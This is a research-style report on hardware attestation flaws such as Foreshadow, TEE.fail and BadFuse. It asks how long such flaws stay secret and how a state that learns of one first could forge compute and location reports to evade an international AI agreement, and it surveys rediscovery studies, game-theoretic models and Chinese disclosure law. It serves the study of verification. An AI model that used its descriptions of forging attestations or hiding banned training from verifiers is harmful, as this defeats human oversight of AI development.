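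Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security firm, knew about part of the flaw from its own research. Intel's advisory credits Lei Shi of Qihoo 360 with independent work on the operating-system variant. Anquanke's *漏洞预警*, a Chinese-language security bulletin, credits the find jointly to Qihoo 360 and a hardware laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and says they reported it to Microsoft. *Microsoft extends thanks to Qihoo 360 for discovering processor vulnerability* (Elley, 2018), on Qihoo's own blog, gives the same account. Neither source dates the report, though it presumably came before publication, since Microsoft thanked the finders when it released its fix.

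Qihoo's discovery fell some way short of a forged attestation. By the company's account, the method could not pick out particular memory without help from other flaws, and neither account connects the discovery with enclaves. But all three flaws had the same cause. Intel had started from the enclave flaw and found the operating system flaw within months, and a capable laboratory might have started from the operating system flaw and found the enclave one.

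There is even less evidence about governments. CERT/CC published its note on 15 August. CERT-EU's *Speculative Execution Attack on Intel Processors* (2018), from the team that protects the European Union's institutions, followed on 16 August, as did an entry from CNVD (2018), China's national vulnerability database. Those dates show when the three bodies told others, but any of them might have known sooner. CERT/CC's note does give an earlier date, 14 April, for when somebody notified Intel. It gives the same date for when the flaw became public, which is four months too early, so 14 April is most likely a mistake for 14 August.

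The Senate hearing on Meltdown took place on 11 July, in the middle of the Foreshadow embargo. Manion told the senators that he expected more disclosures of the same kind. He may have known about Foreshadow, but he could also have predicted more from the three further variants that had come out since January. Thune said that companies had begun giving the government more than a month's notice of new variants, but this doesn't settle whether Manion knew, because Thune could hardly have mentioned a variant that was still secret.

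News of the flaw could also have spread without going through Intel. The researchers' funders included the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays for military research, and Israel's cyber bureau. Funders do not necessarily see results early, and there is no evidence that these two did. The team presented its paper at the USENIX Security conference that August, so the conference's reviewers presumably read it during the embargo. Two states listing everyone who knew would have to consider funders and reviewers, whom a manufacturer might not count.

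Most of the companies Intel told needed to know because of the variants. According to CERT/CC's note, the operating-system variant required changes from operating-system makers, and the virtual-machine variant also required changes to virtualisation software. The enclave flaw needed new microcode, the processor's internal code, which Intel writes itself. Had the flaw affected only enclaves, Intel could have developed the whole repair in private and involved the computer makers only at the end, to distribute it. Knowledge of a flaw that broke only attestation might therefore stay within one company, and one country, for most of its embargo.

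### New microcode and new keys

Intel could not rely on Microsoft or Linux to fix the enclave flaw, because SGX is supposed to work even when the operating system is hostile. Intel's new microcode empties the processor's fastest memory whenever the processor exits an enclave, so nothing remains there to read. Van Bulck and colleagues also advised turning off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core and therefore its fast memory.

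Intel had released this microcode earlier in 2018, under a previous security advisory, so some owners installed the repair before they could have known what it was for. In that respect the embargo worked well, because users had some protection before would-be attackers could read an explanation of the flaw.

Intel used a version number built into SGX to deal with attestation keys that somebody had already copied. The update raised the number, which let a repaired chip obtain keys that an unrepaired one could not. Intel's attestation service stopped accepting signatures from the old group of keys. Anjuna told customers to seal their stored data again under the new keys, because an attacker might otherwise reverse the update and read the data. CERT/CC also suggested re-keying, in case someone had used the flaw.

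The researchers had extracted keys that chips derived from the master secret but did not report extracting the secret itself, so Intel could re-provision the chips without replacing them.

The repair also took time to spread because most computers receive microcode through their manufacturer's updates. Anjuna argued that cloud customers could use attestation to check whether their provider had installed the update, but customers could trust the result only after the old keys had stopped working.

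On 14 August, Anjuna described the old keys as already invalid. Intel does not seem to have said which day it stopped accepting them, and it had reasons to wait. Rejecting them in the spring would have locked out legitimate machines whose makers had not yet distributed the update, and hinted to everyone else that the keys were suspect. If Intel did wait until the summer, its service kept approving reports for months after Intel knew that outsiders could forge them.

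### What those who knew could have done

Those who knew about Foreshadow could have read other people's data, as with Meltdown, and also forged attestations that Intel's own service would accept. Little depended on such attestations in 2018. The enclave flaw affected several generations of Intel's Core processors, which mostly go into personal computers, and some of its smaller server chips. The researchers' example of a victim was someone tricked into giving a fake enclave the key to a cryptocurrency account.

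Intel stated on publication day that it knew of no real-world use of the flaws. But the researchers thought a victim would be unlikely to detect an attack, because it left no trace in typical logs and an attacker who controlled the machine could alter any other logs. Intel's statement is even weaker evidence that nobody had forged attestations. A spy using Meltdown to steal data had to get onto a computer that held somebody else's secrets, where the owner had a chance of noticing. A prover could use Foreshadow to forge attestations on its own machine, where the only logs would be its own, and the verifier would receive a report with a valid signature.

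## How long can a flaw in attestation stay secret?

Foreshadow stayed out of the news for 223 days, yet two teams had reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other. A secret flaw can get out if somebody who knows about it reveals it, or if somebody else finds it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. If the flaw leaks publicly, both states learn of it at about the same time. Rediscovery is worse for two states that check on each other, because the second finder may be the rival's laboratory, which would have no reason to announce it.

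### A leak from a computer maker

In January 2025 the computer maker Asus revealed a flaw in AMD's processors before AMD was ready to announce it. The release notes for a test version of Asus's firmware for a gaming motherboard mentioned a fix for a problem with "microcode signature verification". The Google researcher Tavis Ormandy alerted a public mailing list on 21 January (*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, 2025). He was "not thrilled", because the Asus file was the only public copy of the patch and people were already discussing how to extract it. Anyone who could work out what the patch changed would learn about the flaw before most owners could fix their machines.

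Asus took the page down, and AMD and Google announced the flaw together in February, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. AMD's processors should accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but the signature check was weak, so an attacker could load other microcode. AMD pointed out that the attacker would first need administrator privileges. That requirement protects a company from outsiders, but a prover has those privileges on all of its own machines.

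The flaw mattered for attestation because of SEV-SNP, the AMD feature that protects a rented virtual machine from the computer's owner and attests to what the virtual machine is running. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, write that the flaw let attackers completely subvert the root of trust for microcode. But AMD told SecurityWeek that after the owner installs the repair and restarts the computer, a customer can confirm the repair from the attestation report.

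AMD's attestation keys, like those of Intel's SGX, depend on firmware version numbers. Each chip hashes a secret seed repeatedly, and older firmware receives values from further along the resulting chain. Nobody can reverse the hash, so a machine with old firmware cannot work out the key for newer firmware. A verifier can therefore refuse reports from unrepaired machines, though reports made before the repair remain doubtful.

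Asus leaked the flaw at the stage when computer makers prepare to distribute a fix. Meltdown also became public through work on its fix, but two cases don't establish a pattern. A fix can also go out while the flaw is still secret, as Foreshadow's did. In January 2026, AMD published StackWarp, a flaw that lets a computer's owner corrupt protected virtual machines. AMD told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025.

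### What the rediscovery studies measured

Two American studies in 2017 estimated how often a second party finds a secret flaw. They were meant to inform a debate about whether the US government should keep flaws for spying or have them repaired.

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from the 2002–2016 collection of a private group they call BUSBY. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the group's stock of flaws in a typical year, 0.87 per cent in a typical 90 days, and about 40 per cent over the whole fourteen years.

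For *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 records of flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that two different parties had reported. The records came from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The first version, in July, put the rate of such duplicates at 15 to 20 per cent a year, the range given in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). The researchers then checked the Chrome records by hand and found that some of the duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. Their October revision replaced that range with 12.7 per cent overall, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox, 21.9 for Android and 3.5 for OpenSSL.

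If the chance of rediscovery is a constant *p* per year, the chance within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/365). For Foreshadow's 223 days, that is 3.6 per cent at RAND's rate and 8 per cent at the revised Harvard rate. At 20 per cent a year, the top of the old range, it would be 13 per cent.

The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Ablon and Bogart thought their collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They suggest that people who build exploits privately look for different flaws than people who report what they find, and use different methods. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if any two parties found it, whatever their skill, and included flaws that might be hard to exploit.

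But RAND's data also support a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of disclosure and estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody else disclosed the flaw. That implies about a 13.5 per cent chance of disclosure in a year, or 8 per cent in 223 days, almost the same as the Harvard result. The 5.76 per cent figure is lower mainly because it is a share of a stock that includes exploits of uncertain status and others that had stopped working when programmers rewrote the software. The lifespan estimate leaves those out. About 8 per cent in 223 days therefore seems a fair reading of both studies.

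The assumption of constant risk is doubtful. In the Harvard data, more than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Within six months, 21.6 per cent of the Android flaws had been rediscovered, while the formula predicts about 12 per cent. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. Still, the risk of rediscovery is probably highest in the first few weeks after a state finds a flaw.

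Neither study could count finders who kept quiet. A flaw had to become public to enter RAND's count and reach the manufacturer to enter Harvard's, so neither would include a flaw that A and B both found and hid. Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence about a state's own stock. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws among them. Herr and colleagues warn against treating this as a rate, since nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock the five made up.

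### When several teams search the same place

A second team found Foreshadow within 20 days of the first. At a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent a year, the chance of that would have been about 0.7 per cent. Meltdown also had several independent finders. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records list only one of them, which is one reason to distrust OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate.

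These cases look less strange if the risk varies widely between flaws. Suppose that nine flaws in ten have a 5 per cent chance of rediscovery in a year, because hardly anyone is looking for them, while the tenth has a 90 per cent chance. The average annual chance is 13.5 per cent. Over 223 days, the chance is about 3 per cent for each of the nine and 75 per cent for the tenth. A state that relied on the average would overestimate the risk for most of its secrets and greatly underestimate it for the rest.

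Researchers tend to look for flaws in the same places because they read each other's work. After Meltdown, anybody who studied processors knew that speculative execution was worth a closer look. Ablon and Bogart observe that many people could find even a deeply buried flaw if they all use the same techniques. To judge its own risk, a state would therefore have to ask who else was studying the part of the chip that contains the flaw.

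Attestation hardware is a small field in which the same researchers recur. Jo Van Bulck, from the first Foreshadow team, later worked on the AMD attacks BadRAM and Battering RAM. Daniel Genkin, from the second team, worked on WireTap and TEE.fail. In 2025 the two groups again published attacks on the same weakness within weeks of each other. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all depend on memory encryption that turns the same data into the same ciphertext every time, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 article.

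### Attestation breaks since 2024

Researchers have published attestation breaks every year since 2024, and by 2026 some no longer needed physical access to the machine. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that Battering RAM could defeat AMD's measurements by replaying another virtual machine's state. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, could forge AMD's attestation reports with software alone. The dates for TEE.fail come from Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

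| Break | What it exposed | When reported and published | Manufacturer's response | NVIDIA's attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD's protected memory | Published 2024 | Partial defences | Indirect | Shen and Qin |
| AMD microcode flaw | Control of the processor's microcode | Leaked January 2025, published February | Update that attestation can confirm | Indirect | TechTarget; SecurityWeek |
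| Battering RAM | AMD's attestation measurements | Published autumn 2025 | AMD does not cover physical attacks | Indirect | *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*; AMD |
| WireTap | Intel's server enclaves | Published autumn 2025 | Physical attacks are outside the usual guarantees | No effect shown | Shen and Qin |
| TEE.fail | Intel attestation keys and secrets in AMD's protected machines | Reported to Intel April 2025, NVIDIA June, AMD August; published October | AMD planned no fix | Yes, through the processor | Cybersecurity Help; AMD; SecurityWeek |
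| StackWarp | Programs and data in AMD's protected machines | Patches July 2025, published January 2026 | Update; AMD rated the flaw low severity | Indirect | SecurityWeek |
| Fabricked | AMD's protected memory and attestation reports | Published April 2026 | Update | Indirect | Tom's Hardware; Shen and Qin |
| BadFuse | The secret seed behind AMD's attestation keys | Reported January and April 2026, published May | Security notice on the first part | Indirect | Shen and Qin |

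"Indirect" means the researchers attacked only the processor, on which the NVIDIA chip's guarantees also depend. In TEE.fail, the clearest case, an attacker with keys stolen from the processor could pass NVIDIA's checks while running AI work with no protection, even though NVIDIA's own keys were still secret. A prover could use the same method to run a compute meter outside the enclave meant to protect it.

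The TEE.fail attack needs physical access, and AMD says physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of such attacks puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. When the manufacturer plans no repair, attestations can still be forged after the flaw is made public. Each state then knows that the other can cheat, and neither can predict when that will end.

BadFuse's most serious findings concern AMD's Milan generation of server processors. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the seed from which those chips derive all their attestation keys. An attacker with the seed can sign reports for any firmware version, so a verifier can no longer rely on version numbers to spot unrepaired machines. Most of the remedies they propose would change the chip's circuits or read-only code, which can't be done to chips already in use.

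Shen and Qin work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so in this case a Chinese state institute knew about the flaw before AMD, the American manufacturer. They reported the first part of the attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked for an embargo until 12 May, 126 days later. They reported the second part, which extracts the seed, on 8 April.

The flaw behind the first part of the attack had been partly public for much longer. AMD listed it in a security bulletin in November 2021 without technical details, and Shen and Qin found it by searching old bulletins for something they could use. Any other laboratory could have done the same in the intervening four years. If one did, it could have been forging reports since then, and an embargo in 2026 would not have stopped it.

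A team led by Robert Buhren had already extracted such a seed in 2021, by disturbing the chip's power supply. The rediscovery studies would count these as two separate flaws, each with one finder. But either flaw gives a prover the key it needs to forge reports, so if A finds one and B finds the other, both can cheat, although neither has rediscovered the other's secret. The chance that a rival can already forge attestations is therefore higher than the rediscovery rate suggests, perhaps much higher for a type of chip that researchers have broken several times. Staleus, which appeared in June 2026, gives an attacker full access to the memory of a virtual machine that still passes attestation. Its project page is headed *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*; the interconnect links the parts of AMD's chips.

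NVIDIA's system has fewer published breaks, but this is weak evidence that it is safer, because outsiders find it hard to inspect, as Gu and colleagues note. After AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023, an outside researcher found several mistakes in it. A government laboratory might be willing to spend years on NVIDIA's closed system, and would not publish the results.

### What AI does to the estimates

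The 2017 studies predate AI systems that can find serious flaws. By late 2026 such systems were available in both the United States and China.

The most detailed count of flaws found with help from Chinese AI models comes from a competition to choose China's next encryption standards. In September 2026 the organisers published 119 proposals for researchers to attack. A team from Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China compiled 556 security findings from the first two months. They credited Chinese models with helping to find 63, including 25 critical ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). A model from the Chinese company Z.AI helped with 56 of those 63. In the same week OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft jointly urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption sooner, a step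 made more urgent by AI's growing mathematical ability.

AI can also do much of the work of exploiting a flaw. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's finding that an AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in one hacking campaign independently, with people stepping in only at critical points. Breaking into systems is a different skill from finding a new flaw in a processor, but the finding suggests that a small team can now attempt much more than before.

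The Finnish and Chinese researchers counted flaws that AI helped to find but did not report how often two parties found the same one, so none of these figures is a rediscovery rate. A rough calculation shows how sensitive the old estimates are to search speed. If AI made everyone else's search five times as fast, the 8 per cent chance of rediscovery within 223 days would rise to 34 per cent. At ten times the speed, it would be 56 per cent.

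The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but AI may make them less so. Two laboratories that give the same model the same firmware are likely to get some of the same answers. An early version of this appears in the Chrome data, where Google's automated testing and outside researchers sometimes found the same flaw. Herr and colleagues counted those cases as rediscoveries, reasoning that attackers are likely to obtain a widely available tool too. By that reasoning, a state that finds a flaw with a model anyone can use should assume its rival will find it soon.

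Flaws in hardware may take longer to find than flaws in encryption proposals, whose designers publish everything a model needs to study. Shen and Qin had to reconstruct AMD's undocumented protections and test them on real processors, and the inventors of TEE.fail had to build a device. An AI system can help to analyse firmware, which is often the longest part of the work, but somebody still has to obtain the chip and run the experiments. Both states in an AI agreement would have people able to do this and thousands of the chips, so the delay would protect them more from amateurs than from each other.

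A state with clearly better models can have a different kind of head start. If A's best model can find a flaw that B's cannot, A's secret is fairly safe until B gets a comparable model, and much less safe afterwards, whatever the yearly average. A would have to guess that date without knowing which models B had built but not released. The manufacturer could also catch some flaws early by running the best models on its designs before making the chips. That would not help with the chips already in the two states' data centres, because both states could use each new model to try again to break them.

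## What could a state gain by learning first?

A state that finds a flaw in the shared chips before its rival does can use the knowledge as a prover, to misreport its own computing, or as a verifier, to avoid being fooled by the rival's reports. It may have to choose between these uses, because pressing for a repair means giving up the chance to forge its own reports.

### What each position offers

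As a prover, A could exceed the compute limit without understating its total chip-hours. If A reported that its chips had spent the month answering users' questions when they had been training a banned model, the report would still account for every chip-hour.

Forgery could also hide where chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses having chips attest to their own location, and says such a mechanism would probably have security vulnerabilities. A could forge the location reports and move chips to a secret building while they still appeared to be in the declared one.

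A might also learn the verifier's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using enclaves so that B can test A's model without A seeing the questions or B obtaining the model. Van Bulck and colleagues used the Foreshadow attack to read an enclave's entire memory, and a similar flaw could let A read the questions in advance. A could then train its model to pass, and repairing the chips would not help B until it had also written new questions.

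If B learns of a flaw first, it mainly gains as a verifier by no longer relying on worthless evidence. It can use its satellites and spies to watch A's largest data centres, or ask for extra inspections without saying why. It might also be able to read A's models out of the enclaves, but it would need access to the machines. Foreshadow required running code on the target machine, and TEE.fail required handling the hardware. B would not normally be able to do either in A's buildings, though it might on a cloud machine rented from a company in A, or in one of the small, jointly guarded computing clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for checking declarations.

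B could also choose when to speak. It might accuse A just before a negotiation, or cite the flaw as grounds for leaving an agreement it already wanted to leave. But an accusation may reveal what B knows. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010), in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, recall that the Allies in the Second World War let some German attacks succeed in order to hide their lead in codebreaking and radar. B might likewise let small violations pass to hide what it knows.

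The manufacturer's home state could also repair its own chips first. Intel released the Foreshadow microcode months before it explained what the update was for, so a quiet repair is possible. The repair would protect A's enclaves but would not stop B from forging reports on B's chips. A would benefit most on the day the flaw was published, when its chips already had new keys and B's did not. For some weeks A's reports would count as evidence and B's would not, and A could demand intrusive inspections without having to accept them itself.

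B might notice such a repair, because new firmware has a new hash. A could hide the repair by forging reports that show the old version, but the forgery would break the agreement. Moore and colleagues considered this kind of quiet patching for ordinary software and set it aside because they thought it "would arouse suspicion of adversaries".

### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose A learns of a flaw on day *a*, B learns of it on day *b*, and verifiers stop accepting forged evidence on day *r*. A can then cheat unsuspected for

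min(*b*, *r*) − *a* days,

or not at all if the result is negative. Day *r* may come well after the manufacturer releases a patch, if verifiers go on accepting the old keys. If the manufacturer plans no repair, as AMD did not for TEE.fail, only B's discovery ends the window.

*Disclose or Exploit?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same calculation in a model of two states competing over software flaws. When the rival discloses first, a state's time for exploiting a flaw is the time between its own discovery and that disclosure, minus the time it spent developing the attack. Development time matters for attestation too. Where certificates identify each chip, A may have to extract a key from every machine it wants to misreport. That could be quick if the attack needs only software, but very slow if somebody has to attach a device by hand. A also needs a training run ready to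 start, though it could have prepared one if it was waiting for an opportunity.

For illustration, 50,000 AI chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would together perform about 1.7 × 10^24 a day. A training run at a limit of 10^26 operations would take them about 58 days. The table applies this rate to three intervals from earlier cases and assumes 60 days of preparation.

| Head start | Where the interval comes from | Operations in that time | Complete runs, starting at once | Complete runs after 60 days' preparation |
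|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Time between the two reports of Foreshadow | 3.5 × 10^25 | None | None |
| 126 days | Embargo on the first part of BadFuse | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2 | 1 |
| 223 days | Embargo on Foreshadow | 3.9 × 10^26 | 3, and most of a fourth | 2, and most of a third |

The results depend heavily on the size of the cluster and the limit. Half a million chips would finish the same run in six days, so even a 20-day head start would allow three such runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement sets a limit of 10^24, which the original 50,000 chips would reach in about 14 hours. Keeping head starts short therefore protects an agreement with a high limit better than one with a low limit, though a run just over a low limit also does less harm.

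A doesn't know when B will find the flaw, so it can only estimate the chance that its window will last a given time. If the chance of rediscovery is 8 per cent within 223 days, the rate that best fits the 2017 studies, A has about a 98 per cent chance of getting 58 days before anyone else finds the flaw. If AI made everyone else's search ten times as fast, the chance would still be about 80 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because rediscoveries tend to come early.

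They also leave out a danger to A. B might find the flaw and say nothing, or might have found it before A did, in which case the formula gives a negative number. In either case, A would be sending forged reports to a verifier that knew how to forge them and was perhaps already collecting other evidence.

### Whether other evidence would expose the cheating

The formula assumes that B has no evidence except the attestations. Baker and colleagues list five other kinds of check B might have: devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

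Power sensors should work well against a state that claims its chips are idle, since 50,000 of them use tens of megawatts. They are less useful when A disguises banned training as permitted work that uses as much power. To catch that, B would have to rerun samples of the declared work on computers it trusts, and Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with this method. They also warn that a small fraction of a state's computing could fall within the sensors' margin of error. If A has a million chips, 50,000 are 5 per cent of the total.

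People may be harder to deceive than sensors. A forged training run would involve officials who ordered it, researchers who built the model and specialists who defeated the hardware. There are few such specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious ones. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report a violation. This would work less well for a secret government laboratory whose staff do not publish.

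How good these checks have to be depends on what each state thinks it can win. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a game in which two states each choose whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. Each state's best outcome is to advance while its rival pauses, which is worth *T*. Mutual restraint, worth *C*, is second best, and an open race, worth *R*, is third. The worst outcome is to pause while the rival advances.

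Suppose that a state caught cheating in time gets an open race instead of an unanswered advance. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught in time is below (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*). With invented values of 10 for an unanswered advance (*T*), 8 for keeping to the agreement (*C*) and 2 for an open race (*R*), that threshold is 25 per cent. A secret flaw in attestation would therefore make cheating worthwhile if the other checks alone would catch 10 per cent of cheats, but not if they would catch 40 per cent. The value of learning about the flaw first depends less on the flaw itself than on how much of the checking the parties had left to the chips.

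Detecting a breakout in time matters because nothing in this game can undo one that the rival discovers late. After the flaw became public, B could perhaps use old power records to prove that A had trained a banned model, but A would still have the model.

### If both states learn on the same day

If the manufacturer told A and B at the same moment, *b* would equal *a* and neither would have a one-sided window. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar question about AI models that can find software flaws. It concludes that a defender's welfare depends on the gap between its capability and the attacker's. If both sides get the same model at once, neither has a head start, but the attacker's work still takes less time because a defender has to test a patch and wait for users to install it.

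In an AI agreement, both states would be able to forge reports until day *r*, or for 223 days with a delay like Foreshadow's. Both would know that a clean report might be forged, so neither would learn much from one. The ability to forge reports would be worth more to the state with more chips or better researchers, even though both had received the same notice.

Telling both states about the flaw at the same time might even encourage cheating. Under the ordering in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a state that faces no effective check does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If attestation had been the main check, simultaneous notice would put both states in that position. But if both could strengthen their other checks immediately, simultaneous notice would be much safer than a secret held by one side, because each would know that it needed to strengthen them.

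### Whether the finder would keep quiet

A state that finds a flaw itself has to decide whether to report it. Moore and colleagues modelled this decision for two rival states that use the same software. Each may discover a flaw, and neither can tell whether it is the first. A state that alone knows of the flaw and keeps it secret gains 1, and its rival loses 1. If both know of it and keep it secret, the gain and loss cancel out. Until one of them reports the flaw, each state also loses δ, a value between 0 and 1, because criminals might use it. If either state reports the flaw, it is repaired immediately for everybody, and both states receive 0.

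Two states would be safer if both reported every flaw, but Moore and colleagues found that this arrangement is stable only if δ equals 1. If A is sure that B reports every flaw it finds, then A knows it is the first to find any flaw that nobody has reported. A can keep that flaw secret at little risk, because the worst that can happen is that B finds it later and has it repaired.

States have a little more reason to report a flaw when the public cost is high or rediscovery is likely. Moore and colleagues also ran the model with a separate rediscovery rate, *x*. For evenly matched states, their payoffs imply that both keep the flaw secret as long as the public cost, δ, is no more than (1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*). At a rediscovery rate of 8 per cent, that limit is 0.85. At 56 per cent, the rate for a search ten times faster over 223 days, it falls to 0.28. AI that finds flaws quickly could therefore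 make reporting more attractive. But above the limit only one of the states reports, and the other still hoards. In a second version, where states attack, a state that is quicker to attack than its rival always does so, however weak it is technically.

Several of Moore and colleagues' assumptions fit attestation badly. They treat repair as instant, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. For attestation hardware, reporting a flaw could give the rival months to forge reports, so reporting would have negative value for the finder. It is also unclear what δ should include. Criminals have little use for forged compute reports, so a state that counted only crime would set δ low and hoard flaws, while one that also counted the possible loss of the agreement would set δ much higher. Moore and colleagues suspect that military commanders generally underestimate such shared losses.

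The model also allows each state only one decision. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, let the states act over many rounds and found a case in which both do best to report the flaw and never attack. This is partly because patching is fast and partly because a victim may capture an attack and use it against the sender, which they call ricocheting. Both states attacked until the end of the game when the researchers removed ricocheting from this example, and if they instead slowed one state's patching, the other attacked.

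Neither of these deterrents applies to forged attestations, because B would have no attack to capture and reuse, and re-provisioning is slow. Bao and colleagues also found that players tend to be more aggressive in shorter games, which is worrying if a state expects the competition over AI to be settled within a few years.

The finder must also decide when to use the flaw. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses this choice for a state that may lose a flaw by using it. The analysis relies on two properties, which The University Record defines in *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*. Stealth is an attack's ability to stay undiscovered when used, and persistence is a flaw's ability to stay undiscovered when unused. Forged attestations probably have high stealth, and AI is likely to reduce the persistence of the flaws that make them possible.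 A state willing to cheat would therefore have reason to start early, because using such a flaw probably wouldn't expose it and waiting may mean losing it.

Other incentives favour reporting. Chen and colleagues include the benefits to a state's own manufacturers, users and reputation. State A, home to the chip maker, would therefore have more reason to report than B. *The Cyber Alliance Game* (Benkő and Biczók, 2024) adds a reward for sharing a flaw with allies. Under its payoffs, sharing by both sides is stable between evenly matched states if the reward is at least half the value of a successful attack. That result concerns allies, who might use the flaw themselves, and such a reward would be harder to arrange between rivals.

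These models suggest that hoarding is a serious risk, perhaps more so for attestation than for ordinary software. They are much weaker evidence about what any particular government would do. None of the four models of hoarding includes an agreement that a state could lose if it were caught hoarding, and real governments have their own procedures for making these decisions.

### The cost of suspicion

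A secret flaw can damage an agreement even if nobody uses it. When it becomes public, B will want to know when A learned of it, and A may have no way to prove its answer. This is especially awkward if A is the manufacturer's home state, because B can always suspect that the company told its government.

In the earlier example, a clean report from A lowered B's suspicion from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. If B now thinks there is an even chance that A knew of the flaw in time to forge the report, the same report lowers its suspicion only to about 5 per cent. Even if B thinks the chance is only one in ten, its suspicion is about 1 per cent, a hundred times what it was before B learned of the flaw.

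B then has to decide how to respond to a doubt it cannot resolve. Baker and colleagues describe responses that range from a request for clarification to a precautionary pause, in which A turns off some or all of its AI data centres during an investigation. At $2 per chip per hour, a rental price they use in another calculation, a 30-day pause would cost about $72 million for 50,000 chips and $1.4 billion for a million. A would bear this cost whether or not it had cheated. B might also exaggerate its suspicions to hold back A's research.

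B could instead start a secret training run as insurance. If A detected it, A would see a violation and might start one too, and both states would then be in a race although neither had set out to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based only on verification would become "unstable and dangerous" if key states thought a sudden defection was plausible. The danger is smaller if both governments believe an uncontrolled race would probably end in catastrophe, because each then has more to lose by abandoning the agreement.

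An agreement could also survive only a limited number of such disputes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, neither state will spend more on verification than it gains from cooperation, *C* − *R*. Each dispute uses up part of that gain through investigations and pauses, and disputes could be frequent. Since 2024, researchers have published at least eight attacks on attestation hardware or the processors it depends on.

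## What do national laws require finders to report, and to whom?

A government can learn of a flaw early if the law requires others to report it. Since September 2021, companies that supply hardware or software in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The United States has no general equivalent, though it restricts some of what Americans may send to foreign governments. Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using.

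### China's two-day rule

Three Chinese agencies issued rules on security vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the Beijing law firm Han Kun, sets out what each kind of party has to do.

A "network product provider", which can be a hardware maker, must check a suspected flaw immediately, arrange a repair and file a report on the ministry's platform within two days. It must tell its customers about the flaw and the remedy, and if the fault lies in a component, it must also tell the component's supplier. A provider that refuses to comply, or whose failure to comply has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). That is a small sum for a large chip maker, but the company might be very concerned about its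 standing with the ministry.

According to Duan and Xie's table, China's rules only encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the authorities. This is often misreported as a requirement. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes the law the same way. One of the four databases the rules suggest belongs to a centre that other researchers have identified as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

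The binding duties on researchers mostly restrict what they may reveal. They may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has dealt with it, unless the industry and police ministries have assessed the case. They also may not release tools made to exploit the flaw, or give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's manufacturer.

That exception allowed Shen and Qin, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to report BadFuse to AMD, but it would not have let them warn CERT/CC or an American agency that relied on AMD's attestations. An international inspectorate set up under an AI agreement would probably count as a foreign organisation too, so Chinese scientists would need a special exemption to warn it of an unpublished flaw.

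Lawyers disagree about whether data-centre operators must report flaws, so a cautious operator would presumably do so. Duan and Xie list a duty to check and repair flaws but none to report them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says operators have the same two-day deadline as manufacturers and that the parent Cybersecurity Law requires operators to report flaws to the authorities.

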